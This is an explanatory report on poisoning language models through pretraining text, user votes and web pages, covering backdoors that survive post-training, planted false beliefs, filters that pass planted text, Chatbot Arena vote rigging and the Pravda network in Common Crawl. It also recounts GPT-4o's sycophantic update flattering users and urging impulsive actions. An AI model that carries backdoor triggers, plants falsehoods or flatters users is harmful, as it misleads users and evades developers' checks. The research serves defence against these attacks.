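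*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version of reinforcement learning that maximises the average score minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^((r_A−r_B)/β), where r_A and r_B are their scores. Suppose a model starts by saying in 10 per cent of its answers that California is larger than Texas, and β is 0.5. If 70 per cent of raters prefer the right answer, training cuts the false answers to 2 per cent. If 70 per cent prefer the false one, training raises them to 38 per cent. A smaller β would make both changes larger. Training on ratings therefore shifts the model towards the majority view among raters, and whether this removes poison depends on whether the majority is right.

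Training on feedback directly corrects only the answers that appear in the training, so it misses a backdoor if no prompt contains the trigger. Some false beliefs can escape correction in a similar way. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*), the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If seven of eight answers are right and score 1, and a false one scores 0, the false answer gets −2.65 and each right answer gets 0.38. But if all eight answers are false, they all score the same, so the scores don't change the model. A falsehood that the model repeats every time can therefore be harder to correct than one it repeats occasionally.

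Ratings can still have indirect effects, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests might also refuse them when a trigger follows, even if no rater saw the trigger. Only experiments can show how far this carries over.

### What survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the tokens and used one of four attacks on each poisoned model. Three were backdoors, which made the model write gibberish, repeat its private prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth was belief poisoning, with 50 product comparisons and 50 false factual comparisons. The team then post-trained the models on example answers and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), using public datasets of helpful and safe conversations.

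The effects of three of the four attacks survived. Given the trigger, the gibberish models answered up to 100 per cent of prompts with gibberish. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts when given the trigger than clean models did when given a handwritten request designed to extract them. The belief-poisoned models favoured the planted answers about products and facts more often than clean models did, including on questions worded differently from those in the poison.

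The backdoor for harmful requests didn't make the models measurably less safe. Zhang and colleagues found that the models had never properly learned the behaviour, so post-training doesn't explain the result. Even before safety training, the models couldn't reliably write a coherent answer to a harmful request, and the trigger often made them ramble. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour needs more poison because it is more complicated.

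Gibberish and repetition are much simpler, and the post-training data had no examples of the trigger to counteract them. Repeating a prompt requires some ability to follow instructions, which may be why that attack worked poorly in the smallest model. The planted beliefs didn't depend on a trigger, so post-training could have corrected them. But people seldom ask in general conversations whether HP printers are more reliable than Epson ones, so the training probably included very little about the planted comparisons. A falsehood on a subject that raters often see might not have lasted as well.

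Zhang and colleagues also reduced the share of gibberish poison by a factor of ten at a time. A share of 0.01 per cent worked about as well as 0.1 per cent, and the backdoor still clearly survived post-training at 0.001 per cent, or about a million tokens. They chose gibberish for this test because it was their most effective attack, so the result doesn't establish how little poison would be enough to change a belief.

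Hu and colleagues measured their command-writing backdoor after each stage of post-training. With the company-name trigger, its success rate in the largest agent was 92.0 per cent after training on example answers, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after the final stage, reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The rate had been low before any post-training because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format, so ordinary, clean post-training made this backdoor usable.

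When Hu and colleagues poisoned the model with sample conversations instead of prose that stated the rule, the final figure was only 3.2 per cent. They suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a habit of response without correcting something the model has learned as a fact. They didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, post-training is weakest against statements in ordinary prose, which is what most web pages contain.

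Sanderson and colleagues got a much more encouraging result. They planted a backdoor in the example answers used for fine-tuning, so that the model would comply with harmful requests followed by a certain sentence. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusal examples (about 90) made the attack succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. Preference training on clean data then brought the success rate close to zero in every model they tested.

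The difference probably comes from what the preference data covered. Sanderson and colleagues used preferences about harmful requests, the same subject as their backdoor, and their trigger was a normal English sentence, so it makes sense that the model's refusals carried over. Hu and colleagues used preferences about safe conversation, which has little to do with running a strange command. Their poison also entered during pretraining, which could have made it more durable, but neither study isolates that factor.

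Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. They found that an attacker who poisoned only 0.5 per cent of the refusal examples and reversed 1 per cent of the preference pairs could reach a success rate of 100 per cent in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Poisoning up to 4 per cent of the refusal examples had no effect if the preference data was clean. However, the model in these runs trained on the reversed and clean preferences at the same time, so the reversed ones may have kept the backdoor from being removed instead of reviving it. When the team ran a full round of clean DPO first, a poisoned reward model couldn't bring the backdoor back, which suggests that the clean round had removed most of it.

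All of these models are small, and Souly and colleagues also list as an open question whether their own backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their large training runs and check which remain at the end. This would give much better evidence about commercial models than more experiments on small ones.

### Can ordinary users vote a falsehood into a model?

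According to *SAFER* (2025), one earlier study planted a backdoor through direct preference optimisation (DPO) by poisoning 0.5 per cent of the preference data, and another manipulated models by reversing 0.3 per cent of the labels. Attackers who can only add data may need to add a large poisoned set, however, according to a mathematical analysis by Nika and colleagues cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026). Earlier studies also typically assumed that attackers controlled both the questions and the answers, which a chatbot's users don't.

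In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only type prompts and approve or disapprove of the answers. Because the model wrote every answer, the attacker had to get it to produce a falsehood some of the time and approve only those answers. The team assumed that the developer trains on users' votes without screening them. In the main experiment, the falsehood was that an invented animal called a wag lives in Africa, and 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker.

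Before the attack, the model, Zephyr-7B-beta, chose the false statement over the true one 5 per cent of the time. Afterwards it chose the false statement 51 or 65 per cent of the time, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. Random guessing between two options would give 50 per cent, so at 51 per cent the model may have become unsure about wags rather than come to believe in them.

The effect disappeared when the team simply asked the model what a wag is. The model returned to its original answer even when 2,000 of 5,000 training examples were malicious. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16 per cent of the time. An ordinary attacker is unlikely to cast half the votes that a large developer trains on.

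Votes had more effect when the model already knew both options. With 200 malicious examples, the model wrote code with a known security flaw in 60 per cent of its answers to open-ended programming questions. Hillel and colleagues think it's easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it something new, which would make insecure code a more realistic target for voters than invented animals.

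With false financial news, the model chose the false option 80.7 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent. It still did so 73 per cent of the time when 100 malicious examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, which fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. But the model was again choosing between two options.

Preference training can teach facts, despite the weak results for open-ended questions. When the team put the false statements directly into the training data as approved answers to ordinary questions, the model repeated them in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. A voter has less effect mainly because the approved answer belongs to a contrived prompt, and the model applies only part of what it learns there to the ordinary question.

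The training method also made a large difference. The main experiments used a method that learns from single votes. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), the planted statement appeared in only 11 per cent of forced choices and 5 per cent of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the main results, but 11 per cent is far below the 51 per cent found in the main experiments.

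If such an attack worked, it would affect every user, since they all share the same weights. But the attacker would have to get enough votes into the training data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in 2025. If a developer that large trained on one vote in a hundred, an attacker would need to cast about 20,000 votes to get 200 in, and 20,000 votes would be much easier to spot than 200. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

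### The GPT-4o rollback

Votes can also mislead a developer when nobody is attacking. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't prove that the ratings alone were to blame, because the update changed several things at once.

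It's still good evidence that ratings measure approval, and the answers people approve of are often true but not always. A thumbs-up means someone liked an answer, and people can like an answer because it agrees with them. If an attacker plants a claim that many users already want to believe, honest users may vote for it without the attacker casting any votes. In the earlier calculation, a 70 per cent majority was enough to raise a falsehood from 10 to 38 per cent of answers.

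OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' reaction and launched anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches over such problems even when the numbers look good.

After the model's release, feedback worked well for detecting the problem. By Sunday 27 April, staff monitoring early use and feedback could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. But the sycophancy was easy to notice because it affected a huge number of conversations, and OpenAI had a recent version without the problem. If the problem had been a falsehood planted in the pretraining data,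 the previous version might well have contained it too.

### Expert raters and fact-checked rewards

Developers don't have to take votes at face value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in rating data, and recommends fact-checking, using expert raters and comparing answers with retrieved documents. The GPT-4o episode gives some support for using experts, because a few of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that didn't show up in ordinary users' ratings. However, experts can rate only a few answers, and they are no better than anyone else at guessing a backdoor's trigger.

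Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward based on fact-checking. A checking model compares each answer with web pages about the question and scores it 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. After training, the model made 39.3 per cent fewer false claims in long answers. On two sets of factual questions it gave 44.4 and 21.7 per cent fewer wrong answers, partly because it learned to say "I don't know". Its general abilities barely changed. This is a strong result against ordinary error, and the reward doesn't depend on what users like.

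It depends heavily on the web pages, though, which Chen and colleagues found through Google and treated as reliable. Suppose nine pages give Texas as the larger state and a planted page gives California. If the checking model applies the rule strictly, the right answer contradicts one page and the false answer contradicts nine, so both score 0. The model being trained then scores highest by answering "I don't know". If all the pages are planted, the false answer scores 1 and the right answer scores 0, so training would teach the falsehood.

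The team also dropped any question for which it found fewer than three pages. This was sensible, because fact-checking is unreliable when there is little evidence, but it left many data voids out of the training. A developer could use a curated collection of documents instead of the open web, though it would cover fewer subjects.

For some tasks a program can check the result directly, such as whether code passes its tests. Sanderson and colleagues point out that training on these scores leaves no outside votes to poison. However, it doesn't remove poison that is already in the model. Hu and colleagues' agent was trained this way on command-line tasks, and its backdoor was as strong afterwards as before.

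### Weighting and screening votes

Developers can also give some raters more weight than others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of ratings and removed the raters whose judgements were highly inconsistent. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, this reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Removing careless raters may well improve the data, but it's less likely to stop an attacker, who wants the same falsehood to win every time and can easily rate consistently.

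The best tests of vote screening come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes determine a public ranking, but a developer that trains on votes faces much the same problem with fake votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could identify which model wrote an answer with more than 95 per cent accuracy. In simulations, roughly a thousand votes were often enough to change a leading model's position.

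The attacker also has to wait for the right model to come up. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 prompts. If the site allowed each account 100 prompts a day, that would take 1,000 accounts about two days. Logins, usage limits and bot checks make the attack much harder, even if they can't identify which votes are fake. Chatbot Arena told the researchers that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

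Detecting the fake votes is harder. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested methods for detecting unusual voting patterns, and they worked against simple attacks. But when the attacker cast about 20 per cent of the votes normally, detection accuracy fell to 20 per cent, while the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its effect on the ranking. An attacker with many accounts could disguise the fake votes even more easily.

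Developers could instead make training less sensitive to false votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that most methods for training on a fixed set of preferences deal with random mistakes and few address deliberate attacks, so it proposes new ones. An attacker's votes don't cancel out as ratings accumulate, the way random mistakes partly do.

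## Do filters and models learn during training which sources to trust?

Ratings and complaints come after a model has learned from planted text. A quality filter can keep that text out of the training data, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a bad answer. Text that gets past the filter might still do little harm if the model learned during training to give unreliable sources less weight. But filters and models both need signs of reliability to learn from, and a page can show those signs and still be wrong.

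### What a quality filter measures

FineWeb is a public dataset of about 15 trillion tokens taken from Common Crawl, and its filters are fairly typical. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb uses a blocklist of web addresses to remove adult sites and a language classifier to keep pages that score at least 0.65 for English. Other rules discard a page if at most 12 per cent of its lines end in punctuation, at least 10 per cent of its characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. *Olmo 3* also removed pages whose addresses contained banned words, and deleted boilerplate lines such as "items in cart".

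These rules catch menus, spam and product listings, but a false article in full sentences breaks none of them. A blocklist could block the article's site, but only once someone knows about the site.

Trained classifiers come closer to judging quality. To build FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, developers had a large model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate sample pages for educational value, then trained a classifier on those ratings to score the rest. Pages that scored 3 or more supplied 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises the total to 5.4 trillion.

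A clear lesson on US geography can score well on this scale even if it gives the wrong area for Texas. The large model might detect the error and rate the page lower. But the classifier learns what highly rated pages have in common across thousands of subjects, so one wrong number would probably have little effect on the page's score.

Some classifiers learn from Wikipedia instead. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar collection of web pages tend to favour text from wealthy, educated, urban areas. A filter like this could make data voids worse. If the only honest page about a small town is badly written, the filter may remove it and keep a polished false one.

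Filters also miss some of what they are supposed to catch. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) reports that earlier work found hate speech on 2 to 6 per cent of Common Crawl pages, and that such content persists after conventional filtering. Hate speech should be easier to detect than a false statement, because its wording usually reveals it.

### How much planted text gets through

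Most poisoning experiments put the poison straight into the training data, so they can't show how much of it a filter would have stopped. Two studies from 2026 tested this with realistic pipelines.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues ran planted text through filters from the pipeline behind Olmo 3. The filters applied rules on length, symbols and repetition, then language checks, and finally a quality classifier with a different threshold for each topic. Of the planted text that a crawler had captured, 5.5 per cent passed every stage.

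Olmo 3's filters and final selection would also remove most ordinary pages, letting through about 5 per cent of all pages, leaving deduplication aside. The comparison is rough, because the planted text may differ from the average page in language and topic, but it gives no sign that the filters singled out planted text.

At a survival rate of 5.5 per cent, an attacker has to write about 18 times as much. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would need a crawler to capture about 4,500, which seems feasible. The backdoor that made agents run a harmful command used about 500,000 documents, and getting that many through would take about 9 million. Filters may therefore be more effective against attacks that already need a lot of text. But the rate is an average, and an attacker who knows which filters a developer uses could write documents that are more likely to pass them.

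*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined the output of tools that people use against AI crawlers, including the tarpit Nepenthes. When the researchers reproduced FineWeb's filters, 3.0 per cent of the archived Nepenthes pages passed. They then searched the real dataset. Two of its crawls, with more than 443 million documents, drew on Common Crawl data that included 36 of the archived pages, almost all from a single crawl. The researchers found one of the 36 in the dataset, with a timestamp that matched the archived copy to the second. At a survival rate of 3 per cent, about one of the 36 would be expected to remain.

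Finding one page of babble among 443 million suggests that the reproduced filters behave like the real ones, though a single page won't hurt a model. That similarity matters for the study's more worrying result, which is that published poisoning attacks passed the filters at rates close to those of the clean text they were based on. The filters removed nearly all of the tarpit's pages but barely distinguished poison from ordinary text when the two were similar on the surface. The researchers conclude that developers need to check whether content is correct or where it came from.

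### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

For *Pravda in the pipeline*, DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network's English-language site and found 37 in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easier to collect. Each monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so if the 40,000 came from twelve crawls, they made up about one page in 600,000.

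DFRLab considers it almost certain that this much propaganda will skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The evidence doesn't support so much confidence. We don't know how many of the pages would get through a developer's deduplication and filters. If 5.5 per cent survived, about 2,200 would be left. That might be enough to affect answers about an obscure claim, but it's tiny compared with everything else written about the war in Ukraine.

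DFRLab also tested whether propaganda had reached a model's weights. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the first sentence of an article and had it continue the text. For a January 2023 RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model couldn't reproduce text from "Reliable Russian News", a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

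If a model continues an article almost word for word, that is good evidence that the article, or a copy of it, was in the training data. Failing to continue it is much weaker evidence that the article was absent, because models mostly memorise passages they see many times. DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that getting into Common Crawl isn't enough to get into a model. That may well be true, since Meta filters and deduplicates its data, but the model could also have trained once on each of the 10,000 pages without memorising them.

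Deduplication should have reduced identical copies of the RT article to one. Either Meta's process missed some, or other sites had published versions of the text that differed enough for the process to keep them.

Even though the model reproduced the article, it might still answer a direct question about the laboratories correctly. DFRLab used a model without post-training because chatbots' safety training hides this kind of memorisation. The test therefore shows what the model had stored, but doesn't show whether a chatbot would repeat the article's claims to users.

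We still don't know whether models have memorised text from the Pravda network. Most of the network's articles appeared after December 2023, when this model's training data ended, and few developers release such large models without post-training. DFRLab acknowledges that by April 2026 the model was roughly two generations behind the most advanced models.

Some propaganda stayed out of the training data for technical reasons. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms, has websites that load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so its archive contains empty pages instead of the articles. The crawler did capture paid press releases on the same sites, and the model could give a company's phone number and web address when prompted with the company's name. If scammers' support numbers got into a model's weights in the same way, removing the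 planted page from a search index wouldn't remove them from the model.

### Implicit meta-learning

A model might also learn for itself which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can change how much a model learns from later text. They invented a reliable source and an unreliable one, and checked whether the model then learned more from new statements by the reliable one.

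The researchers started with a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia and a dataset of 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each person's gender, dates of birth and death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced most of the names with random aliases, so the model might train on "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

Separate training examples, called definitions, linked an alias to a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The first word was a tag that identified the source. Definitions with the reliable tag always named a person who fitted the answers, while those with the unreliable tag always named someone who didn't. The tags were random strings, so the model could only learn which one to trust by comparing the definitions with questions and answers elsewhere in the data.

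The first stage of training included about 1,000 people with reliable definitions and 1,000 with unreliable ones, along with five of the six questions about each. The team tested the model on the sixth. Compared with having no definition, reliable definitions improved its answers and unreliable ones made them slightly worse, so the model had learned some false definitions even though they didn't fit the answers it was trained on.

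The second stage introduced new people and new aliases only through definitions, with no questions in the training data to confirm or contradict them. All the new definitions were correct, whichever tag they had. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. It had predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well during training, so the difference was in how well it could use what it had learned.

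The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, and it was larger when the team asked directly which person an alias referred to. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. Part of the reason may be that larger models have learned more facts about the people in the dataset. A model that hasn't learned that Socrates never lived in the UK has no basis for treating a definition that names him as wrong.

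The team found the same effect in Llama 2, two other language models, and a small image-recognition network. A tiny language model trained from scratch on number puzzles also showed it weakly, so the effect doesn't require pretraining on web text.

However, the effect was reliable only when the person's name came last in the definition. This fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Web pages state facts in different orders, so a model might learn to trust a source for only some of its sentences.

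### New sources and trusted sources that lie

Two of the results cast doubt on the hope that implicit meta-learning will protect models from poisoning. In the second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about who an alias referred to, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, and they couldn't explain why. When they combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected.

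If models give unfamiliar sources at least as much weight as proven ones, an attacker with a bad reputation can escape it by registering a new domain. A search engine can rank new sites low until they've earned some trust, but in the two-stage version of this experiment, the model didn't give unfamiliar sources less weight than proven ones.

The second awkward result came when the team made the tags less consistent, so that definitions with the reliable tag were correct only a fraction α of the time and those with the unreliable tag were false equally often. When α was 0.5, the tags carried no information, and the model absorbed definitions more when they fitted the questions and answers. When α was 0.95, it absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag.

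In this test, the model gave more weight to the tag even though the training data included answers that contradicted those false definitions. As with truth discovery, an attacker could exploit this by running an accurate website for years and then adding one false claim. Hacking a trusted site is quicker, which seems to be why scammers have put fake support numbers on university and government websites.

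### Why the effect might arise

Krasheninnikov and colleagues examined two explanations, which could both be right. The first is gradient alignment. For each training example, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to predict that example better. A small training step on a definition changes the error on a related question by about −η g_D·g_Q, where η is the learning rate and g_D and g_Q are the gradients of the error on the definition and the question. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer, but if they are at right angles, the model can learn to predict the definition without getting better at the question.

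Training may make the gradients for definitions and questions more similar when a source has been reliable, because learning the definition is then consistent with learning the answers. The team tested this by measuring the angle between these gradients for the second-stage definitions and questions before the model had trained on any of them. As predicted, the gradients were more similar for definitions with the reliable tag.

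The team also varied the batch size, the number of examples the training program averages over before each change to the weights. Earlier research suggests that small batches encourage gradients to align. Larger batches did weaken the effect, and it almost disappeared when each batch held nearly the whole dataset. But the model also did worse on all types of question, so this isn't conclusive. Large pretraining runs use big batches, but each batch is still a tiny part of the data, so it's hard to say how strong the effect would be there.

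The second explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions from both sources but learns to look up only the reliable ones when it answers questions. To test this, the team used a simple classifier to try to identify which tag had introduced an alias from the model's internal activity during a question. With definitions in the usual order, the classifier couldn't identify the tag. The model therefore probably doesn't check the tag when it answers, although it might still look mainly where it stores reliable definitions.

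The two explanations imply different risks from poisoning. If gradient alignment is responsible, a false statement from a distrusted source has less effect on the model's other answers from the start. If selective retrieval is responsible, the falsehood is still in the weights, and later training might make the model start using it.

A simpler interpretation is that the model learned to read the tags as "is" and "isn't". The team tested this by using those words as tags, without the first stage of training. The model did better with "is" statements than "isn't" statements when asked directly who an alias referred to, but not when asked about facts such as where that person lived, so this interpretation doesn't account for all the results.

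### Training with web addresses attached

All these experiments gave the model a clear tag for each source, which ordinary pretraining data usually lacks. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies mixed with unrelated junk text. Tagging each biography with a special token at the start increased how much of the biographies the models could memorise.

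Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped models recognise a high-quality source, and that domain names such as wikipedia.org could do the same for web pages. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a document in this experiment was useful because its subject came up often in the data, not because it agreed with other text. The junk text was also unrelated to the biographies, so it couldn't contradict them. The experiment showed that a label can help a model learn from a valuable source when the rest of the data is noise, but it didn't test whether the model could recognise a source that makes false claims.

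Gao and colleagues trained models on real web pages, putting the domain name in front of each page for the first 90 per cent of training. They left it out for the rest so that the finished model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests. A model trained without domain names averaged 55.7 per cent with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 per cent.

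Replacing each domain name with a random string worked just as well. The model therefore needed only a label showing which pages came from the same site, even if the label had no meaning. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sites. It may instead just organise the text better, without learning which sites are good. Only the first would help against poisoning, and the results with random strings fit both explanations.

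One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent with domain names. This is weak evidence that the model had become better at rejecting falsehoods, because the ordinary model scored 37.8 per cent with more data and each figure comes from a single run.

Domain names had a larger effect when the team added them to the test questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 60.9 per cent on a commonsense test when the prompt began with a trivia site's address, and 53.6 per cent when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. Invented addresses with suitable names also helped, because the model had learned what kind of text to expect from an address. A fake site with a respectable name might therefore benefit too.

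### Why addresses helped and quality scores didn't

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared web addresses with other labels, using models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from FineWeb-Edu. A model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The advantage depended on the length of the prompt. With five worked examples before each question, the model with addresses averaged 47.8 per cent and the ordinary one 46.7, but with no examples they scored almost the same. The researchers couldn't reproduce the gain Gao and colleagues reported, even using that team's method, possibly because their data and tests were different.

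Labelling pages with FineWeb-Edu's quality scores gave no benefit, although a score should be a more direct guide to a page's quality than its address. Using scores and addresses together gave a lower average than using neither. Fan and colleagues suggested that the two labels gave the model conflicting signals about which pages belonged together.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, found a simpler reason for the first result. FineWeb-Edu rates pages from 0 to 5 but keeps only those that score at least 3 after rounding, so every page in the experiment was labelled 3, 4 or 5. Having only three labels gave the model very little information. The labels did help when the team used the unrounded scores, multiplied by ten. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that web address endings such as "org" helped less than full domain names.

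| Label before each page | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Domain name only | 47.2% |
| Part after the domain name only | 46.9% |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score with finer levels | 47.3% |

The differences between these scores, all from *Beyond URLs*, are small, but they suggest that knowing the site accounts for only part of the benefit. The part of an address after the domain name often summarises the page, so the model can copy words from it and predict the text more easily, whether or not the site is reliable.

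Models can also learn to pick up signs of quality without labels. The team put the same five blank tokens before every page and let the model learn how to use them. This raised the average score to 47.1 per cent, and the model's attention to the tokens varied with the quality of the page. So it had learned to recognise some features of good writing, but an attacker can imitate good writing.

These studies show that source labels can help a model learn more from the same data. None tested whether a model learns to discount false claims planted on some sites. A researcher could take a group of websites with a good record for accuracy and a group with a bad one, add new harmless falsehoods to pages from both, and train a model on the pages with their addresses attached. The researcher could then ask the model about the falsehoods without giving any address. If it repeated those from the unreliable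 sites much less often than those from the reliable sites, that would be good evidence that it had learned from realistic data which sources to trust.

### Is useful text the same as true text?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model favoured the source that helped it predict answers, which in their data was also the accurate source. True statements on the web are often more useful for prediction too, because independent writers describe the same world. A reference site's correct figure for the area of Texas, for example, will also appear in atlases, news stories and school exercises.

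Coordinated falsehoods can be just as useful for prediction. If a hundred sites publish the same false story in different words, a model that learns the story from one site gets better at predicting the other ninety-nine. An accurate report in a local newspaper may not help it predict any other text, so the propaganda site would be the more useful source by this standard. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model this way because they seem to support one another.

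Krestnikov's experiments with maths problems also suggest that training doesn't favour truth for its own sake. Krestnikov tested whether falsehoods lose out when they are more complicated than the truth. The experiment made a single false rule depend on 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. If training penalised complexity, the correct solution's share of the probability should have risen as the rule got more complicated. In the 86-million-parameter model, it fell from 55.6 per cent with one number to between 51 and 53 per cent with more. Krestnikov also cites research which found that models facing conflicting information follow the more formal and polished text, which is easy for an attacker to produce.

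Models seem to learn which outlets have a good reputation. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that the credibility some models assign to eight news outlets correlates with the ratings of a professional media-rating site, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models prefer credible sources when the texts they are given disagree. But a model can learn from articles about RT that RT is unreliable and still absorb the claims in RT's own articles.

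### How much repetition shifts a known fact

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina and colleagues tested whether repetition can change what a model has already learned when nothing in the text marks its source as reliable or unreliable. They continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, such as that the cheetah is the fastest-running animal. The false version of that text named the tiger instead. The text came in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and the team varied how much of it was false.

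When 10 per cent of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 per cent when half the text was false, and to over 55 per cent when 90 or 100 per cent was false. The paper's abstract gives over 55 per cent for the range from 50 to 100, but the detailed results don't support this at 50. About a quarter to a third of answers were ambiguous, so with an even split between true and false text, the models gave the right answer between about a third and half of the time.

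An earlier abstract by Churina and colleagues claimed that beliefs flip with "minimal poisoned exposure". The results for 10 per cent don't fit that claim very well, but beliefs could change quickly when all the text was false. The change became visible after about 1,000 training steps, which the team equates to 100,000 tokens. Their settings allowed up to 1,024 tokens per step, so the true figure could be as high as a million. That is about 2,000 to 20,000 tokens for each of the 52 facts, or roughly 10 to 100 short web pages.

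The training text contained only these facts, so the poisoning ratio is best understood as the share of new text about a subject that is false, not the share of a whole web crawl. An attacker could easily write half of what's published about a small company's refund policy, but not half of what's published about cheetahs. In a real crawl, the model would also train on billions of unrelated pages, which might slow the change or partly undo it.

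The models' answers shifted more on concrete, common facts than on specialised ones. Every fact had the same mix of true and false text in the new training data, so only the coverage in earlier training data differed. Heavy earlier coverage apparently gave little protection by itself. Developers who update a model with new text may need to keep including accurate text about things it already knows.

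A developer couldn't tell from benchmark scores which facts had changed, and the 7-billion-parameter model even improved on a logic test. Copying internal activity from a clean version into the poisoned one restored up to 56.8 per cent of the altered answers. That helps to locate the damage, but a developer who had a clean version could use it instead.

Asking a model the same question in different languages and comparing the answers might help developers find the altered facts. The false text was in English. When the team asked in Russian, the models also gave fewer correct answers, but more of their mistakes were ambiguous and fewer matched the planted claim. This method would work less well against the Pravda network, which publishes the same stories in dozens of languages.

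## Can AI search tell good sources from planted pages?

An AI search tool can check each page's address and compare pages before it answers. How well this protects users depends on which page the model follows when pages disagree, and on whether engineers can remove or demote planted pages before the model reads them.

### Which sources models favour

*Whose Facts Win?* tested how 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, handle conflicting facts. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, building, organisation or similar subject, so the models could not have learned the answer in training. The tables differed on one detail, such as a woman's nationality, and the model had to choose one version. The team used 7,440 of these pairs and showed each pair in both orders, since models often favour an answer because of where it appears.

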